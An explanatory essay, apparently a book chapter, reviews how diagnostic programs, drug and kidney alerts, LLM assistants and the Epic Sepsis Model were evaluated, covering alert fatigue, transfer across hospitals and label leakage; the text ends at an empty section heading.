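Doctors improved by 19 percentage points with forms and a computer, and by 11 with forms alone. A form reminds an inexperienced doctor what to ask and look for. Part of the overall improvement may also have come from doctors giving a diagnosis more often, since a missing diagnosis counted as an error. The share of patients for whom the first doctor gave no diagnosis fell from 14% to 2% over the study. However, firm but wrong diagnoses also became less common, so this can't explain all of the improvement.

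The remaining eight points are the best available estimate of the computer's effect, but the estimate is shaky because Adams and colleagues do not report assigning doctors to the groups at random. They had ruled out randomising patients because the system was meant to change the doctor's behaviour. A cluster-randomised trial would have met that objection.

*Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Sutton, 1989), a review of this research, attributed much of the benefit to structured data collection and some to feedback, and recommended that future work drop the computer and concentrate on those. A later study of 12,506 patients, *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care in patients with acute abdominal pain?* (De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991), supports only part of that advice. It found that data collection forms worked better with computer advice than alone. But forms with a computer-based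 teaching package worked at least as well as forms with computer advice, so doctors could apparently learn beforehand much of what the program would have contributed at the bedside.

A laboratory that adopts a research assistant along with a new template for describing experiments would have the same trouble separating their effects. It can measure the assistant's effect only if the comparison group also uses the template.

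### Carrying the probabilities to other hospitals

The 86% in the example above depends on which patients come to the hospital. Suppose that at a second hospital, only 10% of patients with one of the two diagnoses have appendicitis, perhaps because family doctors refer milder cases. The products become 0.042 and 0.036, and the true probability for the same symptoms is 54%. The figure also depends on how doctors use terms. If those at the second hospital use "guarding" more loosely and record it in 40% of patients with non-specific pain, the probability drops to 37% and non-specific pain becomes the more likely diagnosis. A program using the Leeds figures would display 86% in both cases.

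Hasman reports that both problems arose when the program was used elsewhere, and warns that differences in terminology could make it dangerous. The Leeds team had already checked which findings different clinicians recorded consistently, dropped the unreliable ones and defined the rest, but doctors elsewhere still needed training to use the program well.

In the eight-hospital study, the computers compared each patient with 6,000 others from 13 countries. Their leading diagnosis was right in 68% of the 5,739 cases with a known final diagnosis, far below the 92% in the original 1971 test. Some of the gap may be because registrars examined the patients in the original test, while more junior doctors did much of the examining in this study. Doctors also skipped the computers when a diagnosis seemed obvious, and including those cases would have raised their accuracy to just over 70%.

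The program did worse at three Scottish hospitals. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested it on 6,962 cases there and found it right in 48% to 59%, depending on the hospital. An amended version was right in 56% to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' rule had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. That conclusion is stronger than the figures justify, because a program that is less accurate than a doctor can still catch some of the doctor's mistakes. But the figures do show that the program's advantage over senior surgeons in Leeds did not predict its performance elsewhere.

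Few hospitals used the program routinely. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, followed seven health districts in north-west England that began trials of it in 1987. After a year, only two still used it. The staff they interviewed described a lack of support from consultants, negative attitudes among junior doctors and too little clerical help. Time was another obstacle. Hasman puts a consultation at five minutes, which would take 75 to 100 minutes a day for a doctor seeing 15 to 20 patients.

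### INTERNIST-1 on published hard cases

By 1982 INTERNIST-1 contained profiles of over 500 diseases, which had taken about 15 person-years to produce. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) explains how the program scored them. Each profile listed the findings that could occur in the disease, with one number for how strongly a finding suggested the disease and another for how often patients with the disease had it. Each finding also had a third number, the same for all diseases, for how much it needed an explanation.

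Alcoholic hepatitis, for example, gained 10 points for a history of alcoholism, 10 for spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin, 4 for jaundice, and 20 for a characteristic change in a liver biopsy. It lost 15 points because the patient had no fever, which most patients with the disease have, and 10 more for a moderately important finding that the disease could not explain. Its total was 19.

A disease's total mattered only in comparison with the totals of rival diagnoses. Two diseases counted as rivals if both together would explain no more of the findings than one of them alone. The program accepted the leading disease once it was 90 points ahead of its nearest rival. It then set aside everything that disease explained and started again on the remaining findings. It could therefore diagnose several diseases in one patient, whereas the Leeds formula assumed exactly one. However, INTERNIST-1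 could not take back a diagnosis it had accepted, even if later findings contradicted it.

Miller and colleagues tested the program on difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes from Massachusetts General Hospital. They reviewed 42 from 1969 and kept the 19 in which every major diagnosis was already in the program's knowledge base. They compared the program with the hospital's clinicians and with the expert who had discussed each case in the journal.

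| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated firmly | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, as the leading possibility | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnoses to find | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Wrong diagnoses offered | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 58% of the diagnoses, the clinicians 65% and the discussants 81%. This was remarkable for a program covering such a wide field, but the selection of cases inflated its score. Its developers estimated that its knowledge base covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If the missing ones were no harder than the rest, as they believed, its success rate on all cases would have been roughly 0.58 × 0.75, or 44%. The Leeds team had counted unlisted conditions as errors, which is the fairer way to judge how a program would perform in use, because a doctor with a puzzling patient can't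 know in advance whether the diagnosis is in the knowledge base.

Miller and colleagues wrote that the program did not "possess sufficient reliability for clinical application". Its most common error, which occurred six times, was to attribute a finding to the wrong disease. In one case it treated low blood potassium as a result of the patient's brain disorder rather than a possible trigger, so it never looked for the cause of the low potassium. They wanted to improve the program before it went into a prospective trial, which would measure cost and danger to patients as well as accuracy.

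### Four programs and a grade of C

By the early 1990s, doctors could buy several general diagnosis programs. Quick Medical Reference (QMR) grew out of INTERNIST-1, and DXplain came from Massachusetts General Hospital. Iliad and Meditel used Bayes' rule. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested all four on 105 difficult cases that ten expert clinicians had written up from real patients.

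The correct diagnosis appeared on the list in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a list were relevant, and no program suggested even half of those the experts had thought reasonable. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had missed and, on reflection, found relevant. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs for doctors who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest, though such doctors presumably need the least help. *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Kassirer, 1994), an editorial in the same issue, gave the technology a C in its title.

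Counting a diagnosis as found wherever it appears on a program's list favors programs that produce long lists. Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, pooled 28 studies of general programs and found the right diagnosis on 70% of lists, but the lists from two programs, QMR and Meditel, had more than 40 entries on average. In one case, QMR listed the correct diagnosis 156th.

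### The person at the keyboard

Researchers at a hospital in Calgary reviewed 1,144 consecutive admissions and selected 154 patients who had arrived with an undiagnosed illness and left with a proven diagnosis. Two physicians who knew QMR but were not experts in it independently entered all 154 cases. QMR ranked the correct diagnosis in its top five in 62 cases (40%) for one physician and 56 (36%) for the other. The difference is small enough to be chance, though QMR may have succeeded on different patients for each physician.

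The information available to the physicians seems to have mattered more than which of them entered it. In another study, where all the final test results were available, QMR put the correct diagnosis in its top five for 93% of 27 published cases. The Calgary physicians entered only what a doctor would have known when the patient was referred, which is when a doctor wants suggestions.

Choosing which findings to enter takes judgement. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, had three physicians read each of 36 difficult cases and mark the findings they thought relevant to the diagnosis. In the cases they analysed, all three agreed on an average of only 20% of the findings that any of them had marked, and half had been marked by only one physician. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis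 in 26 cases when given every finding and in 23 when given only those that at least two physicians thought relevant.

Developers know their program's vocabulary and may be unusually good at entering findings into it. ISABEL, a later program that accepted free text, listed the final diagnosis in 95% of cases when one of its developers typed in the key findings. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* cites this result as a reason to test ISABEL next with people who had not built it.

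The largest study of users was *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999), which used the 36 cases that Feldman and colleagues later borrowed. The participants were 216 faculty physicians, residents and medical students at three universities, none of which had developed the programs tested, Iliad and QMR. Each participant worked through nine cases, listing possible diagnoses first alone and then with one of the programs. The lists' average quality score rose from 5.7 to 6.1, and the share containing the correct diagnosis rose from 39.5% to 45.4%.

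That rise of six percentage points was a net result. Participants added the correct diagnosis after using the program in 232 cases, but in 117, about half as many, they dropped a correct diagnosis they had at first. Students benefited most. Some of the small net gain may have come from seeing the case a second time rather than from the software, because no comparison group reconsidered the cases without a program.

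These sessions also took place in quiet laboratories. Only three of the 36 articles that Riches and colleagues reviewed involved people using a program in real time. Reported times per case for the older programs ranged from 22 minutes for Meditel to as much as four hours for QMR.

### What breadth cost

The accuracy figures for the Leeds program (92%) and INTERNIST-1 (58%) are not a fair comparison of narrow and general programs, because the first comes from ordinary emergencies and the second from cases that a journal chose because they were hard. Coverage is a better basis for comparison. The seven Leeds diagnoses fitted 97% of the patients in the 1971 test, whereas INTERNIST-1's 500 diagnoses fully covered only 19 of 42 cases. The narrow program was more complete for the patients it was meant for, and its developers could base its numbers on real cases. But it stopped working well when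 they tried to extend it to gynaecological disorders and indigestion.

However, even with a short list of diseases, the program could still perform worse at a different hospital. Its intended use had to specify the setting and the users' training as well as the complaint. A doctor also had to decide which patients the program was suitable for, which is harder for less experienced users. With a general program, that decision is easier, but someone later has to find the useful suggestion among forty.

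The old accuracy figures have little bearing on today's general models, which don't depend on a few hundred hand-written disease profiles and can read a doctor's notes without anyone translating them into a fixed vocabulary. In 2024, Feldman and colleagues gave their 36 cases to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which are now far behind the best models. With laboratory results included, GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis in 64% of cases and Gemini 1.5 in 58%, compared with 72% for DXplain after four decades of development. The differences could be due to chance.

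Users may gain more from such models too. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians who worked with AMIE, Google's medical language model, raised the proportion of their diagnosis lists with the top quality score from 29% to 49%, a much bigger improvement than Friedman and colleagues found, although the cases and scoring were different. The study also had a better control group, in which clinicians reconsidered their lists using ordinary search tools and ended up with fewer top scores. Counting the correct diagnoses that clinicians dropped after seeing the model's suggestions would be as useful for language models as it was for Iliad and QMR.

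## Drug and kidney alerts

INTERNIST-1 and the Leeds program gave advice only after somebody typed in a case, and few doctors made time for that. Alert software avoids this problem by checking every order or test result, whether or not the doctor wants help. But doctors get so many alerts that they dismiss most of them, including some that matter.

### Why prescribing software warns so often

The software checks each new drug order against the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies, using a table of known problems. A match triggers an alert. The doctor can dismiss a soft alert with a click or two. A hard stop blocks the order until the doctor takes a further step, such as phoning the pharmacy.

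The rules in these tables tend to be broad. A rule may specify two drugs but not the dose, the length of the course or any blood tests the doctor has already arranged, so it also fires for a patient who has taken both drugs safely for years. Harm is also rare, even among patients on a risky pair. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 of them come to harm. A rule that fires for all 1,000 has a sensitivity of 100% and a positive predictive value of 0.5%. If the rule also included kidney function, it might fire for only 200 patients, including four of the five who come to harm. Its positive predictive value would be 2%, so 98% of its alerts would still be false alarms, and it would miss one patient. The same calculation applies to sepsis alarms.

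The people who write the rules have little reason to leave any out. Adding an alert puts almost no burden on a hospital committee or a software company, because clinicians are the ones who spend time responding to it. A company can also expect more legal trouble from a missing warning than from a needless one. This is an inference from incentives, not a measured effect, but it fits the number of alerts clinicians receive.

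Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York between January 2010 and June 2013 (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). Over that time, the clinics' software used more than 3,200 different drug alerts and 126 kinds of reminder about recommended care, such as vaccinations. These alerts and reminders appeared 1.59 million times in about 431,000 visits, an average of 3.7 per visit.

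### Justified and harmful overrides

Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it and go ahead anyway. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the published studies in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The New York clinicians overrode more than 99% of alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and Ancker and colleagues had already left out other kinds of drug alert because of their very high override rates. Clinicians accepted reminders more often, though the typical clinician still accepted only about 19%. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review, still calls alert fatigue the central challenge for this kind of software.

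Many overrides are justified, because the clinician has information that the software lacks. Others have led to medication errors and even deaths. We can't distinguish the two from the override rate alone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts are important and clinicians override 900. They may have accepted exactly the 100 important ones, which would be perfect use of the system. If they clicked at random, they accepted about 10 of the important ones and overrode the other 90.

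Somebody has to read the patients' records to find out which is closer to the truth. Miller, Boro and colleagues did this in 2011 for interactions with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. According to Ancker and colleagues, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides in that study was the number of less critical alerts that appeared at the same time. This suggests that unimportant alerts may make clinicians more likely to miss important ones, as well as wasting their time.

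### Overload or habituation

Alert fatigue has two main explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians have too much information, much of it useless, and too little time to pick out what matters. The other is habituation, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. Hospitals should remove useless alerts if the cause is overload, and could change how the alerts look or retire old ones if it is habituation.

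Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations on the New York data. They could not judge over a million alerts by hand, so they treated an alert as probably uninformative if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. These repeats made up 26% of the typical clinician's reminders and 32% of their drug alerts.

The results mostly supported the overload explanation. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. With each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders, acceptance was a further 10% less likely. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference, so overall workload was apparently not the problem. Drug alerts showed a similar but weaker pattern, perhaps because acceptance was already so close to zero that it could hardly fall.

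The 30% figure has a surprising implication. If a clinician sees *n* reminders per visit, the number accepted per visit is proportional to

*n* × 0.7ⁿ

which is 1.03 for three reminders and 0.96 for four. Adding a fourth reminder would therefore reduce the total number accepted by about 7%, even counting the new one. The typical clinician in the study already received 3.2. This calculation assumes that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, which a comparison between clinicians can't prove. Patients with complicated illnesses trigger more reminders and also leave less time to deal with them, although the team tried to adjust for this. Other research is mixed too. Neither van der Sijs and colleagues nor a later study by Bryant and colleagues found a link between the number of alerts and the override rate.

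To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. Only one showed an early peak followed by a decline. It was for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season had often already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and the team cites a trial by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' response rate to alerts about patients who might join a clinical study fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation probably contributes to alert fatigue for at least some kinds of alert.

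### A block on one dangerous pair

If doctors ignore soft alerts, a hospital can make them harder to ignore. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried this for the combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. In a Penn Medicine press release, Strom called this interaction one of the very few that researchers had shown to matter, so it was a good candidate for a strong alert.

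*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which began at two hospitals in August 2006. The team randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident doctors, to one of two groups. In the comparison group, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who prescribed the two drugs together, which was already hospital policy. In the other group, the software blocked the order. The clinician could cancel one of the drugs or phone the pharmacy to explain why the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could order both drugs without a phone call only by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection in people with weak immune systems. They used this exemption seven times.

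| | Block | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts (hidden in the comparison group) | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (14%) |
| Clinician reordered it | 83 (43%) | 128 (86%) |

The block cut reordering by half. Strom and Schinnar report an 88% reduction, but that is the drop in the odds of reordering (83/111 with the block, 128/20 without), and odds exaggerate the change when an event is common. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

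The university's ethics board had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical. It allowed the trial on condition that the team checked for unintended effects every month. These checks found four patients whose treatment had suffered. One got the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, never got it as a preventive treatment. The other two got warfarin late, one by a day and one by three days. The patients' records showed no resulting infection or clot, but the board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial after six of its planned seven months.

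Four patients is a lot when the block had affected only 52. However, the team did not establish how many bleeds the block prevented, so the trial can't show whether it did more good than harm. The trial's main measure is also a poor guide to this, because it would count a doctor giving up on a needed antibiotic as a success if the drug was not reordered within 10 minutes. The monthly checks revealed the problem. The hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists, and about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, in some cases for good reason.

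### Kidney alerts in six hospitals

In acute kidney injury, the kidneys suddenly become worse at filtering the blood. It affects about 15% of hospital patients and causes no symptoms at first, so doctors often miss it. But software can easily detect it, because creatinine, a waste product, builds up in the blood. Many American hospitals and the National Health Service in Britain introduced alerts for it with little evidence that they helped patients.

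In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested such an alert on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The software enrolled patients if their creatinine had risen by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its lowest level in the past week. It then assigned each patient at random to alerts or usual care. In the alert group, a warning appeared whenever someone who could order treatment opened the patient's record. It offered a set of low-risk tests but no specific advice. Clinicians could silence it for 48 hours by stating whether they agreed with the diagnosis. For the usual-care group, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but did not show it.

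The alerts changed care slightly. Doctors ordered intravenous fluids within a day for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of the others, and recorded the kidney injury on the patient's problem list in 70% and 63% of cases. But patients did no better. Within two weeks, 21.3% of those with alerts had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the others (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The team had designed the trial to detect a 20% reduction, and the confidence interval excludes reductions larger than about 7%.

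A later trial suggests that alert fatigue is not the whole explanation. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, sent kidney alerts with general treatment advice to doctors' phones at a hospital in Nanjing, with a limit of three per patient to avoid fatigue. The doctors responded much more strongly than those in the American trial. They gave new intravenous fluids to 83% of patients with alerts and 62% of the others, and halved the use of anti-inflammatory painkillers that can damage the kidneys. Yet kidney function, dialysis and deaths were no better. An alert can only help if doctors have an effective treatment for the problem it identifies.

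### Are the extra deaths credible?

Results in the American trial differed greatly between hospitals, which the overall result did not show. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died within two weeks (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without alerts (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with alerts than without, but that difference could be due to chance.

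There are good reasons to take the extra deaths seriously. Wilson and colleagues added the comparison between hospitals to their plan before the alerts began at either of the two hospitals, and without looking at any data. Adjusting for differences between patients did not explain the extra deaths. The death rate in the comparison group was also similar to the hospitals' rates in the two years before the trial, which suggests that the alerts did not look dangerous merely because that group was unusually healthy.

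However, the statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears. NephJC (2021), an online journal club for kidney specialists, thought coincidence unlikely because the comparison of deaths at the two hospitals had a P value of 0.003. But the study team divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. There are 15 ways to choose two hospitals out of six, so some pair will often look bad by chance. The planned test of whether the alerts' effect on deaths varied among all six hospitals gave a P value of 0.05. If the alerts had the same effect everywhere, differences this large would still occur about one time in 20. Even if the difference is real, the cause could be something the two hospitals share other than a lack of trainee doctors.

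Nobody has found a convincing mechanism for the deaths. Wilson suspected that doctors had given too much fluid, but neither fluids nor the number of other alerts explained them. NephJC suggests that the alerts may have distracted doctors from other care, or made them afraid of being sued if they did nothing.

Later studies leave the question open. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, tested kidney alerts aimed at patients' medications. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled deaths from that trial, the six-hospital trial and ten other studies. They found no overall increase in deaths with alerts (relative risk 0.96), but an average across studies could hide harm at particular hospitals. They also found 16% more dialysis with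 alerts, but rated the certainty of that evidence as very low.

The extra deaths are therefore a reason for caution but not proof that the alerts killed anyone. They do undermine the assumption that an alert is harmless because it only provides information, which was one reason the researchers did not need patients' consent. They also expose a gap in the trial's monitoring, because the independent board that checked the results during the trial did not look at each hospital separately. The two non-teaching hospitals had only 13% of the patients, so even a large increase in deaths there would have been hard to see in the combined figures.

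### Advice that doctors stop opening

Fatigue can also affect the use of software that doctors choose to open. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, an assistant built on several language models. Researchers tested it for four weeks in one of two parallel units of an emergency department, with 1,138 patients across both. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

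With every additional hour of a shift, the odds that a doctor would open the software fell by 28%. Suppose that a doctor opens it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, which is odds of 1.5. If the decline is constant, the odds after eight hours are

1.5 × 0.72⁸ = 0.11

or a probability of about 10%. A test at the start of the day would greatly overestimate how much help such a doctor gets by the end of it.

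Use also fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Yesil attributes this to fatigue during shifts, but that can't explain a decline from week to week unless the shifts got longer or harder. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases the software was useful for. They were much more likely to open it for radiology consultations, so some of the decline could reflect sensible choices about when to use it.

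A similar drop occurred in a trial of AI-written summaries of patients' records. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that clinicians used 21.5% of the summaries in the first month and 10.5% in the third, even though the tool modestly reduced their reported workload and burnout. More than half had concerns about inaccuracies or other limitations. Evaluators who run a trial for only a few weeks can easily mistake early curiosity for lasting use.

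### Reducing the number of alerts

The simplest remedy is to remove alerts that nobody needs. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff retired irrelevant interaction alerts. The share of alerts they accepted doubled, from 7% to 14%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they paid more attention. If pharmacists accept 70 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 that they always override, accepting the same 70 raises their rate to 14%. Removing those alerts still saves time. To show that it also makes pharmacists more attentive, a hospital would need to check whether they accept more of the remaining alerts than they did before.

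Repeat alerts are an obvious first candidate for suppression. When a New York clinician had overridden a drug alert once, the chance of overriding it again for the same patient that year was 99.9%. Suppressing a thousand of these repeats would therefore lose only about one acceptance. The software should show the alert again if the dose or the patient's condition changes, since the original reason for the override may no longer apply.

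Tiered alerts interrupt the doctor more when the danger is greater. The software might block an order only for the worst drug combinations, show a warning beside the order for moderate ones and leave minor ones for the doctor to look up. The colours in AI Consult work in a similar way. The Pennsylvania trial showed that even a well-chosen block needs a quick override for patients who are exceptions.

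Timing also matters. Staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it to do something else. The kidney alerts in the American trial appeared at that moment. Some staff also reported little fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them, so a survey that finds little fatigue doesn't necessarily mean the alerts are useful.

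Another approach is to let software learn which alerts each doctor ignores and hide them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists this among the methods that have proved feasible at single hospitals, along with tiering and asking doctors to justify overriding a serious alert. But software that learns only from clicks can't distinguish a justified override from a mistake, so it could hide a warning from a doctor who keeps wrongly ignoring it.

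Hospitals therefore need to measure each alert separately. They can record how often it appears and how often clinicians act on it, then have a specialist review a random sample of the overrides. Before showing a new alert to clinicians, they can run it silently to see how often it would fire. If an alert might affect patients' health, they can also have the software show it for a random half of patients, as the kidney trial did.

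Developers of research assistants can use the same methods. Suppose software checks 100 citations in a scientist's draft, two of which are wrong. If it catches both but also flags 10% of the correct ones, the scientist gets about 12 warnings, 10 of them false. After a few such drafts, the scientist may start dismissing every warning. The developer should therefore have someone check a sample of the dismissed warnings, because a click log doesn't record which ones were right.

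## The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt antibiotics improve a patient's chances, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many milder conditions. Software that warns of sepsis therefore has to combine many weak signs into a risk score, whereas a kidney alert needs only one blood test.

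Epic Systems makes the electronic record software used by 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model as part of that software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model took its data straight from the patient's record, so nobody had to connect a separate system or type in a case, as MYCIN's users did. Hospitals also had a reason to adopt it because US health authorities judge them partly on sepsis.

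The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the estimated probability of sepsis, each x is a variable from the patient's record and each b is its weight. In Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, said the model used 50 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic chose the weights using more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Every hospital got the same weights. The software produced a score from 0 to 100 and updated it every 15 minutes. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

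The public knew little about the model's accuracy. Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* notes that this range was a confidence interval from three sites, reported without a point estimate. Epic said its customers could see everything about the model, but three years after its release there was still no adequate independent evaluation.

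### The Michigan validation

The University of Michigan's hospital was one of those customers but had supplied none of the development data. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalisations there between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. The counts below are for an alert threshold of 6.

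| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Its positive predictive value was 12% (843 of 6,971 flagged hospitalisations), so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, compared with about 15 patients picked at random.

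In most of the 843 cases the alert had little to add, because doctors gave antibiotics in good time anyway. They had not done so in only 183. The model therefore flagged about 38 hospitalisations (6,971 / 183) for each one in which the alert could have made a difference. Over the 318 days of the study, it flagged about 22 new patients a day, and the alert could have helped about four a week. If each assessment took five minutes, staff would spend about three hours per potentially useful alert. That might be a good use of their time if it reliably brought treatment forward, but a study of stored scores can't show whether doctors would have acted on them.

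The meta-analysis supports Michigan's result. It pooled three studies of the model, covering more than 900,000 patients or visits, and found an AUC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse at those that arguably needed it most, where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

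### Epic's reply

Jercich quotes Epic's response in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said the Michigan team had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning a hospital should do first. In its view, a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, and a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

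The last point is fair, since the model was meant to support doctors and catching even a few extra cases could matter. The argument about the threshold is weaker. Six was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan's own operations committee had chosen it for alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would still have missed the same 1,709 cases and probably more. The AUC would not have changed.

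The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic developed the model on patients whose hospitals billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Under this definition, a model can score well by predicting when clinicians will recognise sepsis, even if its alerts give them no new information. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies, which look for signs of inflammation or infection together with failing organs. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that hospitals bill differently and clinicians miss some cases of sepsis.

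### How timing changes the score

As an example of label leakage, suppose that a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Medication orders are among the model's inputs, so its score jumps at 10:15. At 11:00 the patient's results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluator who counts every score before 11:00 would credit the model with a 45-minute warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis first.

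*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that in 85% of sepsis cases at Michigan, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The team then evaluated the model on 77,582 hospitalisations in three ways.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
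| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row includes scores from patients who already had sepsis, so it does not measure prediction. In the bottom row, the model did no better than chance. About 5% of its alerts were correct, roughly the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis.

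Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the model also has less data early in a hospital stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders from clinicians. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger fall suggests some of its apparent accuracy came from doctors' own suspicions.

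A test of a research assistant can leak the answer in the same way. If the assistant is asked to explain why an experiment failed, and its input includes the scientist's order for a replacement reagent, a correct answer may just repeat what the scientist already suspected.

The length of the prediction window matters too. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied two county emergency departments in Texas. Of the 7,183 visits with an alert, 2,253 (31%) involved sepsis, but with a six-hour window the positive predictive value was only 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes.

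### More alerts during COVID-19

The model stayed the same in spring 2020 while the patient population changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

Part of the reason was that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have equalled only 14% of the remaining patients. Instead, alerts rose by 43%, to 1,363 a day. Michigan turned its alerts off in April after nurses reported getting too many.

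The team did not check how many of the extra alerts were correct, so it is unclear whether the model had become less accurate or was correctly flagging sicker patients. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. Still, counting alerts every week takes little effort and needs no reference standard. If the count rises suddenly, the hospital should review a sample of the alerts, and somebody needs the authority to switch the software off during the review.

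### The revised model

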